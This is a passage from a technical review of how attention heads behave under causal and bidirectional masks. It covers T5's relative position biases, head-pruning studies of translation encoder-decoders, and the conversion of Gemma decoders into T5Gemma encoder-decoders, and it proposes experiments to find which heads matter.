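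They also blocked attention to chosen groups of patches. In images where the model had mistaken parts of a ceiling for sky, blocking attention to the patches labeled "sky" helped the model correct the mistake faster in later layers, while blocking attention to the correctly labeled ceiling patches left more errors. This is causal evidence that attention between patches improves their hidden states. But the experiment blocked every head in every layer at once, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

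A same-weights test would restore the causal mask among the image tokens of the trained bidirectional model. If first-patch accuracy fell close to 0.62, the model would depend on the new links at run time. If it stayed near 0.76, most of the gain would come from changes in the weights. Restoring the mask in one head at a time would then show which heads matter most for the first patch.

### Finding the heads behind the gain

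GLM, a single-stack model from 2022, suits the same-passage comparison better than the released UL2 model. Samuel and Charpentier describe its position encoding as complicated, so a researcher would have to check that moving text from the input to the generated part doesn't also change the text's encoded positions. None of the studies cited here reports head-level measurements for UL2, U-PaLM or GLM.

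Samuel and Charpentier's models are a more practical choice. They are openly available, use a standard architecture with rotary position encoding, and have 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. They were trained on prediction under both masks, so an induction head would have been useful under either. Because they use MNTP, the head's target is in the same place under both.

A researcher could run a model with the prefix mask and restore the causal mask in one head at a time, within the context only. Accuracy would be too coarse to show each head's effect, because a one-point gain spread over many heads would be tiny per head. Comparing the log probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong answers would detect smaller effects.

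If restoring the mask in a few heads removed most of the gain, their attention patterns would show whether they are next-token heads, induction heads that use later copies, or something else. If no single head mattered, the researcher could restore the mask in whole layers, or in groups of heads with similar scores, to see whether the gain is spread across the model or heads are compensating for one another.

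## T5 and other encoder-decoder models

A prefix language model runs the same heads under both masks, whereas an encoder-decoder usually has separate heads for each mask, plus cross-attention heads that connect the two stacks. A function that one head performs in an ordinary decoder may therefore be split between heads in different blocks. Researchers have disabled and pruned single heads in encoder-decoders, but mainly in translation models from 2019 and 2020. The evidence on pretrained models such as T5 is mostly learned position biases, averaged attention maps and task scores.

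### How the blocks divide the work

Maka and colleagues studied decoders that process a source text and its translation as one sequence. They found "general-purpose" heads, which improve translation when they attend to any of several relations between words. In a standard encoder-decoder, a head can form only the kind of link its block allows.

| Query and key | Ordinary decoder | Encoder-decoder |
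|---|---|---|
| Input token to earlier input | Self-attention | Encoder self-attention |
| Input token to later input | Blocked | Encoder self-attention |
| Output token to input | Self-attention | Cross-attention |
| Output token to earlier output | Self-attention | Decoder self-attention |

Suppose a model's input contains "Maria Lopez" and its output so far ends in "Maria". In an ordinary decoder, a previous-token head writes "Maria" into the hidden state of "Lopez", and an induction head at the second "Maria" uses that information to attend to "Lopez" and copy it. In an encoder-decoder, the first step could happen in the encoder and the second in cross-attention.

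Because the encoder has no causal mask, a next-token head can also write "Lopez" into the hidden state of the first "Maria", and a cross-attention head can then get the surname by attending to "Maria" itself. A prefix-matching test for cross-attention should therefore score attention to both "Maria" and "Lopez", because a head that copies this way would score zero if only "Lopez", the usual target, counted. The future attention share doesn't apply to cross-attention, since the query and the keys belong to different texts.

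Span corruption makes a third route possible. If a placeholder replaces the second "Lopez" in the input, the encoder can compute the surname at the placeholder, and cross-attention only has to retrieve it. These routes are inferences from how the blocks connect. None of the studies cited here measures induction heads in an encoder-decoder.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter decoders with a dedicated copying component. On one test, the rest of the network had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary decoders, yet the models copied better. If cross-attention takes over copying in a similar way, T5 could have few induction heads in its decoder self-attention and still copy well.

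*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction head in decoders. Token-level heads copy text verbatim, while concept-level heads copy whole words and handle word-level translation. An encoder-decoder has to use cross-attention to retrieve token-level or concept-level information from the input.

### Reading direction from T5's position biases

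T5 stores part of each head's directional preference as plain numbers, which anyone with the weights can inspect without running the model. It adds a learned bias to each attention score:

$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = c_{ij}^{(h)} + b^{(h)}_{\text{bucket}(j-i)}$$

Here *c* is the content score, which measures how well the query matches the key, and *b* depends only on the head and the offset between the two tokens. Each head has 32 biases, and each bias covers one distance or a range of distances, called a bucket. With *B* buckets for one direction, the bucket for distance *d* is

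$$\text{bucket}(d) = \begin{cases} d & d < B/2 \\ \min\left(B-1,\; \frac{B}{2} + \left\lfloor \frac{B}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2d/B)}{\ln(256/B)} \right\rfloor\right) & d \ge B/2 \end{cases}$$

*Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) gives this rule for earlier tokens, the only ones a causal decoder needs. T5's decoder uses all 32 buckets for them. In T5's code, the encoder splits its buckets by direction, so *B* is 16 for each. Entries 0 to 15 of its table cover the query itself and earlier tokens, and entries 17 to 31 cover later ones. The encoder never uses entry 16 because it corresponds to a later token at distance zero, which can't exist. Each distance up to 7 has its own entry, and the last entry in each direction covers all distances of 91 or more.

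In a hypothetical example, an encoder head processes a query at position 100 of a 200-token text. If all content scores are equal, each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its bias.

| Tokens | Number | Bias | Total weight before normalizing | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, two or more places away | 98 | 0 | 98.0 | 32.2% |
| Previous token | 1 | 5 | 148.4 | 48.8% |
| The query itself | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
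| Next token | 1 | 3 | 20.1 | 6.6% |
| Later, two or more places away | 99 | −1 | 36.4 | 12.0% |

The future attention share is 18.6%, compared with 50% for even attention, so this head's biases favor earlier tokens. A softmax over the table's entries alone would give the previous token 79% instead of 49%, because it would count each bucket once, however many tokens the bucket covers.

Published plots show strong positional preferences but give little information about direction. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) plots the biases of a pretrained T5 encoder, in which head 1 favors nearby tokens and head 27 suppresses them in favor of distant ones. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) calculates preferences at signed distances by applying a softmax to each head's biases, and finds that several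 heads strongly prefer a fixed relative position. But its model is a T5-style network trained on SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, so the values don't describe pretrained T5.

The biases leave out the effect of content. Suppose a word 30 places after the query in the example has a content score 6 points higher than the other words. With the same biases, it now receives 33% of the attention, and the share of attention on later words rises from 19% to 45%. A researcher therefore needs to compare the spread of the biases with the spread of the content scores on real text.

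T5 also shares its biases across layers, as *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* explains, so head 3 in the first encoder layer has the same biases as head 3 in the last. If one of them is a previous-token head and the other isn't, the difference has to come from content scores. A researcher can test this by swapping the biases for earlier and later tokens in one head of one layer. The biases set the head's direction if its attention peak moves from the previous token to the next, while content scores set it if the peak stays where it was.

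Removing the causal mask from T5's decoder without further training creates a problem with the relative position biases. T5's code assigns a distance of zero to every later token in the decoder, so each head would give all later tokens the bias it learned for the query's own position. The resulting attention pattern would partly reflect that choice in the code.

### The architecture comparison in the T5 paper

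In 2019, the T5 paper compared encoder-decoders, causal language models and prefix language models under the same training procedure. Each model trained on about 34 billion tokens, very few by current standards, before fine-tuning on each task. The table gives validation scores for models trained to restore missing text. GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding, SQuAD tests question answering, and the last column gives BLEU scores for English-to-German translation.

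| Model | Relative parameters | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 | 26.98 |
| Encoder-decoder, shared weights | 1 | 82.81 | 80.63 | 70.73 | 26.72 |
| Encoder-decoder, half the layers | 1 | 80.88 | 77.59 | 68.42 | 26.38 |
| Prefix language model | 1 | 81.82 | 78.94 | 68.11 | 26.43 |
| Causal language model | 1 | 74.70 | 61.14 | 55.02 | 25.09 |

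All of these models except the one with half the layers need about the same amount of computation. Across ten training runs of the full encoder-decoder, the standard deviations for the four columns were 0.24, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.11. The gap between the prefix and causal models is therefore far too large to be noise. The gap combines the effect of the mask during training with its effect on the finished model.

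The T5 paper's result may not apply to other setups. Artetxe and colleagues' ordinary decoder and prefix model, each with 125 million parameters, scored within a point of each other after fine-tuning. Their models classified each text from a final token, whereas the T5 paper's models had to generate the answer as text.

The T5 version that shares parameters between the encoder and decoder is the most interesting for studying heads, because the same self-attention head runs with bidirectional attention on the input and with a causal mask on the output. It scored only 0.47 points below the full model on GLUE, so separate heads for each mask are evidently not essential for good task scores. The paper doesn't include an analysis of what the shared heads do. This version also beat the prefix model, and the paper cites this as evidence that a separate cross-attention block helps.

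### Roles in translation encoders

Voita and colleagues trained translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers of eight heads each. The positional heads had sharp attention patterns, with the largest weight averaging above 0.8. The syntactic heads show how an encoder uses both directions. For each relation, the table gives the accuracy of the best head in English-to-Russian models, followed by the accuracy of always picking the most common relative position. WMT and OpenSubtitles are translation datasets, and OpenSubtitles consists of film and television subtitles.

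| Query and target | Usual direction in English | WMT | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to verb | Later | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb to subject | Earlier | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Verb to object | Later | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to verb | Earlier | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Adjective to noun | Later | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Noun to adjective | Earlier | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |

On WMT, the best head in each pair attends in the direction a causal mask would usually forbid. On subtitles, the subject and object relations show the opposite pattern, so the encoder has no general preference for later tokens. A count of syntactic heads from only one dataset could easily be misleading.

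One head in the first layer attends to rare words. In subtitle sentences with at least one word outside the 500 most common, its largest attention weight fell on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. Under a causal mask, such a head could only find the rarest word up to the current position. The head's largest weight is low on average, so a search for sharp attention patterns would miss it. But Voita and colleagues estimated that it contributed far more to the model's predictions than any other head in its layer.

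To test which heads the model needs, they multiplied each head's output by a learned gate *g* and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

A larger *λ* closes more gates. The researchers kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't learn to take over the roles of the pruned encoder heads. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left, the model still had every role they had identified. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track syntax, so a role can survive after the head that performed it is pruned.

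*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) tested the value of particular directions more directly. Most encoder heads in its translation models had attention patterns fixed in advance. Disabling one pattern at a time across all encoder layers showed that the previous-word, next-word and earlier-context heads mattered most. The models used next-word information, but the test doesn't show that an encoder would learn this pattern unaided, because the designers imposed it. Disabling the learned attention did much less damage when the decoder had six layers instead of one, so a deeper decoder can make up for some of what the encoder lacks.

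### Cross-attention is hardest to prune

When Voita and colleagues added gates to the heads in all three attention blocks, the encoder lost heads first. The table gives the number of heads left in their English-to-Russian WMT model.

| Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 |
| 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 |
| 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 |
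| 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 |

In the decoder, the self-attention heads that survived pruning were mostly in the lower layers and the cross-attention heads mostly in the upper ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mainly model the target language, while the upper layers bring in the source text. In a decoder-only model, the self-attention heads have to do both.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, disabled heads without retraining. Their English-to-French model had six layers in each stack and 16 heads in every attention block. Disabling a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for four of those BLEU rose. They then removed all but the best head in one layer at a time. This lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, from 36.05, in the last cross-attention layer. It lowered BLEU by at most 1.55 points in any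 other layer, and by at most 0.04 in any decoder self-attention layer.

Michel and colleagues also pruned heads from each type of attention separately. Translation quality collapsed when they removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads, but BLEU was still around 30 when they kept only 20% of the heads in either encoder or decoder self-attention.

Both studies found, using different methods, that cross-attention is the most sensitive block. This doesn't mean that its heads are more specialized, because cross-attention is the only route from the source text to the translation, whereas a token's hidden state can bypass self-attention and still reach the next layer. An ordinary decoder has no such block, so its heads could look less important individually even if they do the same work. A fairer comparison would group a decoder's attention links by type, as in the table of blocks above,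 and disable only those from output to input.

### Attention maps from T5

Studies of heads in T5 itself are much less detailed. *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation* (2025) fine-tuned T5v1.1-base, a later version of T5, to translate sign language from body positions in video. It plots encoder attention for each of the 12 head numbers, averaged over layers, and reports that each has a distinct pattern. Heads with the same number in different layers are separate heads, but they share a set of position biases, so the averaged patterns may largely show those biases.

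The paper averages cross-attention over heads. The averaged attention moves forward through the video as the translation proceeds, and in one example it spikes at frames 46 to 48, when the signer makes the sign for "SIGN". This is evidence that the block aligns text with video, but it doesn't show which heads produce the alignment. The paper reports no test in which those heads are disabled.

*Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) trained T5 variants in which the heads of a layer exchange information, and found this particularly useful in the encoder. That finding is based on task scores, and the exchange makes it harder to assign a function to any one head.

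### T5Gemma: three copies of each decoder head

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, built the T5Gemma encoder-decoders from Gemma 2, an ordinary decoder. The encoder starts with all of Gemma 2's weights but uses bidirectional attention, so before further training it is Gemma 2 without the causal mask. The new decoder starts with the same self-attention and feed-forward weights and keeps the causal mask.

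Gemma 2 has no cross-attention. If the encoder and decoder are the same size, cross-attention starts as a copy of the self-attention weights. If a large encoder feeds a small decoder, as in the 9B-2B model, it starts from random weights. Training then updates only cross-attention for the first 1,000 steps, and all the weights after that. The models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, using either UL2's mixture of tasks or prefix language modelling. In prefix language modelling, the encoder received the first half of a text and the decoder learned to produce the second half, with help from a larger model's predictions.

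As a control, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also trained a second version of the 2B-2B model with a causal mask in the encoder. The scores are averages over two different sets of tasks, so they can only be compared within a column.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B, causal encoder | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| 2B-2B, bidirectional encoder | 49.7 | 46.4 |

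Bidirectional attention in the encoder raised scores by 4.1 points after pretraining and 4.7 after instruction tuning. The version with a causal encoder still beat Gemma 2 after instruction tuning, so removing the mask doesn't explain the whole gain over Gemma 2.

Unlike the other models discussed so far, a same-size T5Gemma model has three descendants of each original head to compare, one each in encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. Gemma 2 2B has 208 such original heads, in 26 layers of 8. If a previous-token head's attention still peaks at the previous token in the new decoder but not in the encoder, bidirectional attention is a plausible cause. Checking the same head in the causal-encoder version would then show whether the change came from removing the mask or from being part of an encoder.

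The cross-attention copy is the least likely to keep its role. A self-attention head in layer 5 learned to process the hidden states that enter layer 5, but its cross-attention copy applies the same key and value weights to the encoder's final output. A previous-token role also has no obvious equivalent in cross-attention, because the token before the query is in the output and the keys come from the input.

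Training may have changed the other two copies substantially too. When Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues averaged the weights of models trained with UL2 and with prefix language modelling, the merged models performed similarly to the originals or much worse. They suggest that the two objectives had led to very different solutions. BidirLM's merging succeeded after much shorter training and included further fine-tuning, so the findings don't conflict. But the failed merge is a reason not to assume that a T5Gemma head still does what the Gemma 2 head it was initialized from did.

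### T5Gemma 2 and merged attention

Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, applied the recipe to Gemma 3, again with about 2 trillion tokens of UL2 training. They replaced the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention with a single merged block. For decoder hidden states *X* and encoder outputs *H*, each head computes

$$Q = XW_q, \qquad K = [X; H]\,W_k, \qquad V = [X; H]\,W_v$$

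The semicolon joins the two sets of tokens into one list. A single softmax covers the output so far and the whole input, so more attention to one leaves less for the other. In a test on a Gemma 2 version, merging lowered the average score from 47.8 to 47.5 and cut the number of parameters by 6.5%.

Merged attention makes a decoder head much easier to compare with the head it was converted from, because both can attend to input and output. The head's output is a mixture like the one derived earlier for unmasked heads, with the future attention share replaced by *g*, the share of a query's attention that goes to the input. A researcher could run Gemma 3 on the input and output as one text, calculate *g* for each head, and compare it with the same head in T5Gemma 2. Sink attention needs to be treated separately, because a sink on the first token counts towards the input share in Gemma 3, while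 T5Gemma 2's decoder has its own first token, and a sink there would count towards the output share. That token can also attend to the whole input, whereas the first token of an ordinary decoder can attend only to itself.

A second comparison is possible with the smallest encoder, in the 270M-270M version of T5Gemma 2. It descends from a 270M Gemma 3 model, and Boizard and colleagues also converted Gemma3-270M into a text encoder. If both groups started from the same checkpoint, they retrained the same 72 heads with bidirectional attention in two different ways. Comparing the results could help test whether the original weights predispose particular heads to attend to the next token. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues report only task scores, so these comparisons have yet to be made.

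### Conditions that differ from an ordinary decoder

Even the first decoder layer in T5 can use the output of the entire encoder through cross-attention, whereas a second-layer head in a decoder-only model can use only what one layer has computed about the input. A cross-attention head in T5's first decoder layer could therefore complete an induction step that needs a later layer in a decoder-only model. Finding a role in an earlier decoder layer of T5 doesn't mean that the model needs less computation for it, so counting the encoder's layers as well gives a better comparison.

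T5's encoder also has a different training objective from BERT's. It makes no predictions of its own, and the training signal reaches it only through cross-attention. Its heads learn whatever helps the decoder, which may not be what helps BERT predict a hidden token at that token's position. T5Gemma 2's encoder is also trained indirectly, whereas the decoder it was converted from was trained to predict the next token at every position.

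Different position encodings complicate comparisons between T5 and Gemma. T5 can give the previous and next tokens unrelated biases, but it uses the same biases in every layer. Gemma's rotary encoding links the two directions because both depend on the same queries and keys, but each layer has its own weights. If T5 has more next-token heads than T5Gemma, position encoding could be the reason, even though both encoders have bidirectional attention.

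Parameter sharing affects what counts as a separate head. In Gemma 2, pairs of query heads share keys and values. T5Gemma 2's merged attention block uses the same weights to attend to the input and to the output, so retraining one kind of attention can change the other. In T5 and the original T5Gemma, cross-attention has its own weights, so a researcher can disable it or restore its initial values without changing the self-attention weights.
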